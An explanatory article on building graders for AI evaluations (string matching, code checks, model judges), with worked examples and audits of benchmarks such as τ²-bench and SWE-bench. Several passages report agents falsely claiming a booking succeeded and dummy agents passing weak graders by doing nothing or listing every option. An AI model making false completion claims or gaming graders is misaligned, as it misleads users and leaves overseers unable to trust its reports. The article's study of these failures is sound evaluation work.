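# Choosing a grader for an AI evaluation: string matching, code checks and model judges

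## What a grader is and the three ways to build one

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it an input, records what it does and uses a rule to decide whether the result is good enough. The grader applies that rule. It can be a line of code that compares two words, a program that runs a test suite, or a second language model with written instructions. When a developer reports that a system solves 70% of its tasks, the figure is the share of tasks that the grader marked as solved, so grading errors can make that figure wrong.

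Developers run evaluations to compare versions of a model, to decide whether a product can ship, and to notice when a change has broken something. They also use graders in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores each response, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Much of the research on how graders fail comes from this kind of training, where the usual terms for graders are "verifiers" or "checkers".

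### One task from prompt to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, defines the basic terms and illustrates one of them with a flight booking. An agent here is a language model that works over many steps and can call tools such as a search function or a database. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to book the direct flight from Boston to Denver on the morning of 12 March. The *task* is this request together with the criteria for success, for example that the reservations database must end with exactly one new booking for that flight in the customer's name. Each attempt at the task is a *trial*. Evaluators usually run several trials because the same model behaves differently from run to run.

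In one such trial, the agent looks up the customer's details, searches for direct flights and calls the booking tool. The tool returns an error because the card on file has expired. The agent then tells the customer, "Your flight has been booked." The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including the messages, the tool calls and the error. The *final state* is what is true in the environment when the trial ends (Anthropic calls this the "outcome"). Here, the database contains no new reservation. The *grader* turns the trial into a verdict, which should be a fail in this case. The *score* of the evaluation is the share of trials that pass.

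Real benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks, work in much this way. In one of them, τ²-bench (Barres et al., 2025), a simulated customer talks to the agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks from τ²-bench and describes their grader. A program replays the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the agent's database ended in exactly the same state. The agent must also have told the customer every fact that the task lists. The grader multiplies the two results, each 0 or 1, so failing either check fails the trial. A language model also rates whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that rating doesn't affect the score. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) ran 50 of these airline tasks with four customer personas each, for a total of 200 trials per agent configuration.

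Agents often claim success when the database shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorted 1,730 failed τ²-bench trials by the agent's last message. In 616 (35.6%) the agent claimed to have completed an action, and in 753 it admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over. The other 361 did not clearly fit either group. These counts are rough because the sorting used text patterns such as "successfully" and "all set", so a trial in which the agent did book the flight but got another detail wrong could be counted among the 616. Developers have begun to track this behaviour. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a model), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned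 behaviours.

### Text, code and model

A *string grader* checks whether the output matches a stored answer exactly, contains a given phrase, or fits a pattern. Albert (2024), in *Building evals*, gives a very simple example in which the system must say how many legs an animal has, and the grader tests whether its output equals the stored answer. For a fox that lost a leg and then magically grew back two, that answer is "5", so an output of "5 legs" would fail. In the flight booking example, a string grader that searches the last message for "has been booked" passes the trial, although no booking exists.

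A *code grader* is a program that computes the verdict. It may run unit tests on software that the system wrote, check that a file has the required structure, compare two numbers within a tolerance, or inspect the final state. In the booking example, it queries the database for a reservation with the right customer, flight and date, finds none, and fails the trial.

A *model grader*, often called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted or trained to give the verdict. *UniACE* (2026) contains a judge prompt for the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The judge receives a list of expected outcomes and the conversation, and must return a brief reason with a score of 1 if the answer fully satisfies the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt doesn't include the database. The judge can still mark the Denver trial as failed if the conversation includes the tool's error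 message. If the conversation includes only the messages between the agent and the customer, the judge's only evidence is the agent's claim.

| | Cost per verdict | Speed | Repeatability | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grader | Almost nothing | Immediate | Same text, same verdict | Put the two strings side by side |
| Code grader | Low, plus upkeep of the test environment | Immediate for a query, minutes for a long test suite | Same verdict, provided each trial starts from a clean environment | Find the check that failed and run it again |
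| Model grader | At least one model call | As slow as the model's answer | Can change between runs on the same output | Read the model's explanation, revise the prompt, try again |

The cost of grading is easy to underestimate. As Albert points out, a team writes its questions and reference answers roughly once but pays for grading at every re-run. Running 200 trials for each of ten versions of an agent requires 2,000 verdicts.

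A fault in the grader can look like a fault in the system being evaluated, which makes debugging harder. OpenAI's *Graders* documentation describes a Python grader that returns 0 whenever the grading code crashes, and a model grader that records 0 whenever the judge's answer is not a number. OpenAI marks the crashed result as invalid, but both kinds of zero lower an average score as much as a zero for a bad output.

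People check all of these graders against human grading. Anthropic credits it with "gold standard quality" and recommends it for calibrating model graders, which means comparing the model's verdicts with those of experts and revising the prompt until they rarely differ. Human grading is slow and expensive, so few teams can use it for every trial. Two experts can also disagree about the same output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human judgment defines what is correct, and that any disagreement among the humans is either absent or settled by a rule fixed beforehand. Most talk of a grader's "errors" depends on a similar assumption.

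Writers classify graders differently. Anthropic has three groups, code-based, model-based and human, and counts string matching as code-based, along with unit tests and checks of the final state. OpenAI lists four types: string check, text similarity, Python code and model graders. A text-similarity grader scores how close an output is to a reference answer from 0 to 1, and a threshold converts the score to a pass or a fail. (OpenAI is retiring this tooling. According to its *Deprecations*, it announced the end of its Evals platform on 3 June 2026, set the shutdown for 30 November and points users to another tool, Promptfoo.) *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare an output with. Its "answer checkers" test a final answer against a reference, and include string rules, numeric tolerances and symbolic algebra. Execution-based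 checkers run the output, and model-based verifiers judge it.

None of these schemes is wrong, but string matching deserves its own name because a string grader can check only the text it receives, while other code can run that text or check the world it describes. The Denver booking example depends on this difference.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A grader that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a bad output that the grader passes, like the unbooked flight under the phrase search. A *false fail* is a good output that the grader fails. In an example Anthropic gives from τ²-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while booking a flight, and the evaluation as written failed it for what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer. An airline might disagree about the loophole, in which case the verdict was right. *Towards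 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises the database check of the older τ-bench as deterministic and free of subjectivity. The check is repeatable, but somebody still had to decide which final state counts as success, and if that decision was wrong, the program will repeat the mistake on every run.

To measure the two kinds of error, we need outputs whose true quality is known. In an invented example, careful human graders have sorted 100 outputs into 80 good and 20 bad, and we run the grader on all of them.

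| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 72 | 8 (false fails) | 80 |
| Bad output | 4 (false passes) | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- The false-fail rate, *a*, is the share of good outputs that the grader fails: 8/80 = 0.10.
- The false-pass rate, *b*, is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes: 4/20 = 0.20.
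- The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails: 16/20 = 0.80, which is 1 − *b*.
- Flag precision looks at the table from the other side. Of the 24 outputs that the grader flagged by failing them, 16 really are bad, so it is 16/24, or about 0.67.
- Youden's *J* is 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.70.

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed *J* in 1950 for medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If *J* is below 0, the grader fails good outputs more often than bad ones. Simple agreement with the human labels can make an uninformative grader look good. For example, a grader that passes everything would agree with the humans on 80 of these 100 outputs, but its *J* is 0 because its *a* is 0 and its *b* is 1.

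Unlike *a*, *b* and *J*, flag precision depends on how many of the outputs are bad. If the same grader gets 50 good and 50 bad outputs, with *a* and *b* unchanged, it flags 40 bad ones and 5 good ones, for a flag precision of about 0.89. Someone who reads flagged transcripts by hand will notice the difference, though the grader is the same. The two error rates also shift the score, in the earlier example from a true 80% to a reported 76%.

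Research papers use other names for these quantities, and some are easy to misread. Papers on graders usually treat a pass as the "positive" result, so Gupta and Joshi call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. Lee and colleagues call 1 − *a* the *sensitivity* of a judge and 1 − *b* its *specificity*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses both words in the same way. Readers from medicine or software monitoring, where the "positive" is the disease or fault to be detected, will expect sensitivity to mean the catch rate, but in these papers the catch rate is the specificity. Swapping the two labels doesn't change *J*, because it subtracts both error rates equally.

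"Precision" causes more trouble, because papers on answer checkers usually use it to mean the share of passed outputs that really are good. In the table above that is 72/76, or 95%, for the same grader whose flag precision is 67%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics and found precision above 99%, so an answer that passes one is almost certainly correct. But average recall (1 − *a*) was only 86%, which means the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. Given 80 good and 20 bad outputs, and assuming for simplicity that it never passes a bad one, a checker with that recall would fail about 11 good outputs along with the 20 bad, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Anyone who thought "99% precision" described the flags would waste time looking for errors in correct answers.

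Whether a grader is good enough depends on which failure the evaluation is meant to catch. For the Denver booking, a database query shows whether the reservation exists, which even a carefully worded phrase search can't do. But the query can't detect whether the agent was curt with the customer about the expired card.

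## Stating the failure and checking that the task can be graded

### From a complaint to a statement

Most evaluations start with a complaint. Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise customer-support calls for whoever takes the customer's next call, and the staff say the summaries are bad. A grader can't check for "bad", so the complaint has to become a statement that is true or false of a single summary, such as "this summary leaves out something our representative promised the customer".

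Someone has to read calls and summaries to find that statement. In this invented example, the support manager reads 60 calls alongside their summaries and writes one line about the first thing wrong with each bad summary. She then sorts her 22 notes. Nine summaries leave out a promise, seven are too long, four credit the customer with something she never said, and two have other faults. She starts with the missing promises because they are the most frequent fault and probably the most harmful. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and looking for them in the bug tracker and the support queue.

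The long summaries may need no grader, because nobody told the model how long a summary should be. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) points out that many teams discover their system misses preferences they never wrote down, and that they should fix the prompt before they build an evaluator. If the summaries still exceed 100 words after the prompt sets that limit, a word count will catch them.

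The statement about promises needs more work. "We'll refund you by Friday" is a promise, but it's unclear whether "I'll see what I can do" is one, and the manager may not have considered the question before she saw the phrase in a transcript. She should also write a separate statement for each fault. If one statement covers both missing promises and wrong dates, the developer can't tell from a fail which of them to fix.

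### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this experience *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading outputs. They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who use language models in production tried it on a task of extracting named entities, such as companies, from tweets.

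Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to "most" after seeing how much the outputs varied. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag from a tweet while others gave "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to decide whether dropping it was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

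Some of these changes may not be improvements. The hashtag question revealed a real gap in the criterion, but the relaxed proper-noun rule is more doubtful because the two participants moved the standard towards what the model happened to produce. Inconsistency over time is also a problem. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants adapted them to the outputs they saw and a new model would produce new outputs. Their evidence is limited, because the participants worked on a task the researchers supplied and some stopped after ten grades.

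Later studies support this, though one found that the list of criteria can settle early while experts keep changing how they interpret it. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), eight experts from fields such as healthcare, education and law used a scoring tool called Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Most added or deleted a criterion or two early on and then rarely returned to the list, but all eight went on to refine the rules for scoring. They annotated only three to eight inputs each, so they had few chances to see anything unexpected. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team whose experts made their criteria more descriptive on first review, then found disagreements with the model grader when they compared its ratings with the chatbot's outputs.

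Drift also affects comparisons between versions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had the same participants rate AI-generated ideas in two waves and fitted an automatic evaluator to the first wave. If ratings rise in the second wave, the ideas may be better or the raters' standards may have changed, so the study corrects for drift before attributing any of the rise to better ideas. A small team can do something similar by regrading a batch of old outputs whenever it changes a criterion.

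*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented spreadsheet task to show how a rubric can look complete until someone applies it. A user asks for a column of totals on one sheet and no changes to the others. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and unmodified other sheets. One attempt enters a formula in each row. Another pastes the same sums as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as somebody edits the data. Both get full marks under the rubric. A third restyles a header on another sheet, and the rubric leaves unclear whether that counts as a modification.

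They then tested the idea on a spreadsheet benchmark by using actual attempts to repair rubrics. On the 27 tasks where attempts from three model families led to a repair, the rubrics' coverage of the benchmark's required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on a single attempt did not produce a similar gain. But the more varied attempts also led to some bad repairs, including one kind that accepted a mistake all three models had made, much as the two practitioners had relaxed their rule about proper nouns. Reading varied outputs helps, provided someone still considers what the user needed.

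### Why an underspecified task has no usable grader

Graders can also interpret the same sentence differently from the start. Every participant in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took it to mean that the model should ignore any entity that appeared as a hashtag, while another wanted "Nike" in the output without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character. The code matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and further grading could not help the first participant because all the candidate checks were based on the same interpretation.

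The same thing happens when the ambiguity is in the task. Suppose the company in our example asks its model to "list the promises made in this call". The representative promised a refund, and the customer promised to send a photo of the damaged parcel. The request could reasonably mean only the company's promises or those of both speakers, and nothing in the prompt or the call shows which is intended.

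Any grader for this task has to either count the photo as a promise or leave it out. If the reference answer contains only the refund, the grader applies reading A and fails a system that correctly listed both promises. If the reference contains both, the grader fails a careful system that took reading A. A grader with no fixed reading will be inconsistent, passing a list in one run and failing the same list in the next.

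If a solver never makes a mistake once it has chosen a reading, and it chooses A with probability *q*, then a grader that enforces A passes it with probability *q*. If half of competent solvers read the task each way, *q* is 0.5 and the solver scores 50% despite making no mistakes. A grader that applies each reading half the time also gives 50%, whichever reading the solver chooses. Running more trials only makes the estimate of that 50% more precise.

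Changing the type of grader doesn't fix an underspecified task. A string grader stores one list or the other, and a code grader compares the output with one set or the other. A model grader can weigh the wording of the task, but the wording allows both readings. If the context shows a judge what the author meant, a solver with the same context can work it out too, and the task was not underspecified. If the judge has extra information, such as a reference answer that the solver never saw, it is enforcing a requirement that nobody gave the solver.

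The damage is worst when the evaluation compares models. Let *s* be a model's ability, meaning the share of tasks it gets right on its own reading, and let *u* be the share of underspecified tasks in the set. If an answer on the wrong reading always fails, the expected score is *s* × (1 − *u* + *uq*). Take a set in which 30% of the tasks are underspecified:

| | Ability *s* | Takes the grader's reading, *q* | Expected score |
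|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.80 × 0.97 = 78% |

Model X is five points better than Model Y but scores about five points lower, only because Y tends to interpret ambiguous tasks the way the grader's author did. That tendency may be of no use to a user who meant the opposite.

If a task is ambiguous, the grader's error rates also depend on who interprets it. Two people who read the task differently will disagree about which outputs are good, so they will calculate different false-fail rates for the same grader.

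### Cases from published benchmarks

The missing detail can be small, as in a case Anthropic describes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs that an agent does on a command line. An audit found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent could write a working script, save it in another sensible place and fail.

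The other case comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In several tasks in its time-horizon benchmark, the instructions were to optimise until reaching a stated score, but the grading required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions and stopped at the stated score lost marks, while models that ignored it did better. The task text was clear enough, but the grading didn't match it.

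In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define two conditions that a benchmark can fail to meet. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a positive result from the grader indicates success at the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. They found task validity faults in seven and outcome validity faults in seven.

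An underspecified task can fail on either outcome validity or task validity, depending on how we define success. If success means doing what the task's text says, the agent succeeded even though its script was at the wrong path for the tests. The grade was therefore wrong, and outcome validity fails. If success means passing the tests, the grade was right, but a skilled agent can still fail, so task validity fails.

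Flaws in task validity can also inflate a system's score. Some tasks in τ-bench, the older version of the airline benchmark described earlier, are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed these tasks, because doing nothing counted as success. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

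OpenAI has measured how common such faults are in two programming benchmarks that take their tasks from the history of real software projects. In the older one, SWE-bench, each problem pairs a report of a bug or missing feature with the code change that resolved it and the tests that accompanied the change. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. Those tests were written to check one particular change, not as a general standard for solving the problem.

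Because the first version of SWE-bench had faults, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement.

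| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 tasks | 731 tasks (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged from prompts, tests and model attempts |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, and another team to re-check every reported fault | AI agents with access to the code, then a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
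| Faulty tasks | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 in the review by agents, 249 in the review by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1%; OpenAI's own estimate is about 30% |

The figure of 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find broken ones. Still, 82 faulty tasks out of 500 is a lot for a set that engineers had already cleaned. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

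In 75 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests enforced requirements that the solver could not see. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, about 49, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one report was a request for a diagram tool to show type information. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the report, so a correct fix with any other function name crashed the tests. In another 18.8%, about 26 tasks, the tests covered functions that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two others. When a requirement is hidden like this, *q* is close to zero, since few solvers would guess it.

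OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, which were in its training data. On such tasks, a higher score can reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than more skill.

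For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI names four main kinds of fault: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little, so that incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews differ most on the last kind, which the engineers gave as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have faults that reject good work. The engineers found about 180 and the agents about 170, a little under a quarter of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set and gives a similar estimate, with 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

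The highest pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests can explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions may explain the rest. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

### Checking a task

Four checks catch most of these faults, and it makes sense to do them in this order because the early ones don't require any trials.

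**Two experts reach the same verdict independently.** Anthropic uses this as its test of a good task, and adds that the experts should be able to pass the task themselves. Both experts get the task text and the same handful of outputs, which should include different approaches, but not the reference answer. If they disagree about the list with the photo in it, each writes down what the task required. The two notes usually differ on a requirement that the task failed to state. Experts from the same team may interpret the task in the same way, so at least one should come from outside. Statistics for agreement matter more later, when there are many verdicts to compare. Careful reviewers still miss problems, as the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified show.

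**A reference solution passes.** Anthropic recommends keeping a known working output that passes all of a task's graders, which shows that the task is solvable and that the graders run as intended. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of olympiad mathematics in which some problems ask for a concrete object, such as a colouring or a tiling. It includes such a problem only if a reference example passes the checking program through the same interface that models use.

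The reference solution has to pass, but that doesn't show that other correct solutions will. In SWE-bench, the reference is the original code change, and it satisfies tests that were written for it. It contains a function called `get_annotation`, so running it can't reveal that solutions without that function will crash. A second solution, written by someone who has read only the task text, is a much better test. The reference can also be wrong. When Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 rubric repairs, the agents judged the benchmark's reference spreadsheet to be at fault in 11 of the tasks. It also helps to run an empty submission and check that it fails.

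**The task states everything that the grader checks.** A task author can check this by going through the grader one condition at a time and finding the sentence that tells the solver about it. The file path, the function name and the threshold would each have failed this check. Zhu and colleagues ask that a task state the required format when the grader matches answers. The author doesn't have to reveal the tests. For example, "Save the script as `run.sh` in the home directory" tells the solver what to do without revealing how the grader will examine the script.

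A requirement should count as stated if the solver can reasonably find it out. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the reviewing agents had access to the project's code because nearby files and conventions often settle what a prompt leaves open. An auditor who ignored that context would call almost every realistic task underspecified.

**A task with zero passes over many trials is worth inspecting.** According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is usually broken. Ten failures are much weaker evidence, because a model with a true pass rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but 100 times in a row less than 1% of the time. Some tasks are too hard for the model, so zero passes are a reason to read the transcripts, not to delete the task. Another warning sign, according to Zhu and colleagues, is an agent that fails easy tasks or succeeds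 only on difficult ones.

This last check misses the evenly split task, which has a pass rate near 50% and so looks moderately difficult. Comparing passing and failing transcripts for the same task can reveal the problem. Anthropic says failures should "seem fair". If the failing transcripts show competent work on a different reading of the task, the fault is in the task.

### Repairing the task or dropping it

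A task that fails a check needs narrower wording, a grader that accepts more answers, or removal. For the list of promises, the task could say "list the promises that our representative made". Or, if staff would be equally happy with lists that include or omit the customer's promises, the grader could accept both.

Narrowing suits details unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a file path. It works less well when real users leave the same detail open, because the evaluation will then be easier than actual use. Widening suits tasks where several outputs serve the user equally well. The diagram task could have checked the finished diagram for the type information, which is all the report asked for, and ignored function names. A wider grader may let bad outputs through, so the team should try it on known bad outputs before relying on it. Either approach could have fixed the METR tasks,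 by changing the text to say "exceed the threshold" or changing the grader to accept scores that reach it.

Widening the grader takes less work than narrowing the task text, because a team can regrade the trials it has stored. Narrowing the text changes the input, so the team has to run every model on the task again. After either repair, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Dropping a task takes the least work, and it is the right choice when nobody can say what success would have been. But a team that inspects only its favourite model's failures and drops any task that looks unfair will raise that model's score. The team should also inspect some passes and apply the same rule for dropping tasks to every model.

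### Can ambiguity itself be graded?

One objection is that real requests are often ambiguous, so an evaluation that removes every ambiguity no longer resembles real use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) make a version of this point in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. They distinguish *ambiguous* tasks, which lack the information needed to pick one interpretation, from *vague* ones, which don't say where to draw a line. In their example, raters judge whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. They argue that removing all such items is generally not an option for judgments about harm.

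Their solution is to give each item a *valid response set*, which contains every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation. A model's answer is graded correct if it is in the set. In simulations, grading against a single correct answer underestimated performance, and the error grew with the share of indeterminate items.

Writing out the full set of valid answers for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues also calculate bounds. Suppose a model matches the single stored answer on 70% of items, each stored answer is valid, and 20% of items have more than one valid answer. The model's true performance is then between 70% and 90%, because it could have given a valid answer that was marked wrong on at most 20% of items. If we also know which items have more than one valid answer, and the model missed the stored answer on half of them, the upper bound falls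 to 80%.

Accepting every reading works when the readings can be listed and the user would be content with any of them. It works badly when the user wanted one particular thing, and on yes-or-no questions. If both answers to the Cheesehead question are valid, every model passes, so the item doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable and write them down, which makes the specification longer.

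A related approach keeps several valid labels when people grade outputs. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how teams choose a model grader by comparing it with human ratings. Usually each human must pick one rating per item, even when two seem correct. A model that accepts the same two ratings as the humans may appear to disagree with them because it picks the other one. Another model may look better than it is because it breaks ties the way the humans do. Models X and Y differed in the same way when they read the tasks.

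In the study, raters instead give every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings, though the typical gap was smaller. Collecting every reasonable rating suits judgments such as tone or harm, where informed people disagree and the disagreement is worth keeping. It takes more of the raters' time, and the team still needs a rule for when a minority view counts as reasonable.

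The remaining option is to grade whether the system asks a clarifying question. For many products, asking is the best response to an ambiguous request, and an agent that guesses should fail. The test environment must then include someone who can answer, such as the simulated customer in τ²-bench. The test set also needs clear requests for which asking is a mistake, or a system that always asks will get full marks. Anthropic met a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. An evaluation that only tests whether the model searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so the team also included questions that the model should answer from memory.

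For the list of promises, such a task would specify that the request leaves open whose promises to include and that the agent must ask before answering. It would also specify that the simulated manager will reply "only ours" and that the final list must contain the refund and leave out the photo. Two experts could grade that task and agree, because its author has decided everything the original left open.

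## Comparing an answer with a reference: strings, numbers and formulas

When a task has one correct answer, the cheapest way to grade it is to compare the output with a stored reference answer. The grading program usually does this in three steps. It *extracts* the answer from the output, because models tend to surround an answer with working and explanation. It then *normalises* the answer, removing differences that don't matter, such as a final full stop. Finally, it *compares* the result with the reference. Any of these steps can cause a false pass or a false fail, and a good comparison can't make up for extracting the wrong text.

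### Extracting the answer

Suppose a question asks how many parcels a company shipped over two days, and the model writes, "Monday had 12 parcels and Tuesday had 30. The total is 42, or 3.5 dozen." The correct answer is 42, but a rule that takes the first number gets 12, and one that takes the last number gets 3.5. Taking the whole last line works unless the model ends with something like "Let me know if you need anything else". A search for the text after "The answer is" finds nothing, because the model wrote "The total is".

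A more dependable method is to tell the model in the prompt to tag its answer, either by putting it between `<answer>` and `</answer>` or inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that many mathematics benchmarks use. The program then reads only the tagged text, but it still needs a rule for outputs with no tag and for outputs with two.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had trouble with extraction on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In July 2024 the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on a set of hard competition problems. Later that year ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why another strong model had done much worse on mathematics than its base model, the version without extra training in following instructions. The leaderboard team replied that the grader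 looked for the words "Final Answer: The final answer is" and did not count correct answers in any other form. The prompt showed this wording in a few worked examples. Base models tend to continue a text in the style of its examples, which probably explains why they did better.

In February 2025, Hugging Face used a new checker to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

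### Normalising it

Each normalisation step rescues some good outputs and erases a difference that occasionally matters.

| Step | Good output it rescues | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | "paris" for "Paris" | "CO" (carbon monoxide) matches "Co" (cobalt) |
| Remove all spaces | "x + 1" for "x+1" | "1 1/2" becomes "11/2" |
| Remove all punctuation | "42." for "42" | "4.2" becomes "42", and "-5" becomes "5" |
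| Remove commas from numbers | "1,500" for "1500" | "1,5", which means one and a half in much of Europe, becomes "15" |
| Remove units | "5 km" for "5" | "5 miles" becomes "5" |

Narrow rules avoid most of this damage. A program can remove full stops only from the end of an answer, and convert miles to kilometres instead of deleting the units. It should normalise the reference the same way, or the reference "Paris" will never match an output lowercased to "paris".

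### Comparing text

*Exact match* requires the two strings to be identical. It produces few false passes, but it fails "NYC" when the reference is "New York City" unless the author has listed both as correct answers.

A *substring match* checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the output, so it tolerates extra words. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of real websites, has both exact and substring matching. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes these as `exact_match` and `must_include`, along with a third option, `fuzzy_match`, which uses a language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

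The words around a matched reference can change the meaning. If the reference is "Paris", a substring match passes "The capital is not Paris". It also passes "It could be Lyon, Marseille or Paris", so a model can pass by listing every option. Short references such as "4" may appear in an output by chance. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers all three problems: negation, listing and guessing.

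They tested listing on τ-bench with an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, only two percentage points more than the do-nothing agent described earlier. It passed 9.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 6.0% for the do-nothing agent.

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues attribute a 5.2% overestimate of performance on WebArena to string matching. In their detailed findings, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and also blame the model judge, which accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". So 5.2% is better read as an upper estimate for both faults together. In one of their examples, which doesn't involve substrings, the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8 when the reference was 63 minutes. The question was how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport.

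WebArena's graders also produced false fails, marking correct answers as wrong. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer. This reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent it reports.

Simple precautions can prevent some false matches. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, matches only at word boundaries, so "10" doesn't match inside "100". Its tasks can also specify strings that must not appear. Excluding "Lyon" would catch the output that lists three cities, but it would also fail the correct answer "Paris, not Lyon". The checks in *TimeWarp* agreed with a model judge on 99.87% of a set of collected runs. This suggests that the two methods are consistent, but high agreement is weaker evidence if most of those runs were successful.

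A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `(12 March|March 12)` accepts the date in either order. Regular expressions give the author more control than substring matching, but the author has to foresee every acceptable form, and a small mistake in a long pattern is hard to see.

*Token-overlap F1* gives partial credit for shared words, and is common in question answering. Let *c* be the number of words that the output and the reference have in common. Precision *P* is *c* divided by the number of words in the output, and recall *R* is *c* divided by the number in the reference. (These describe the overlap between two texts, not the grader's errors.) The score is

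F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

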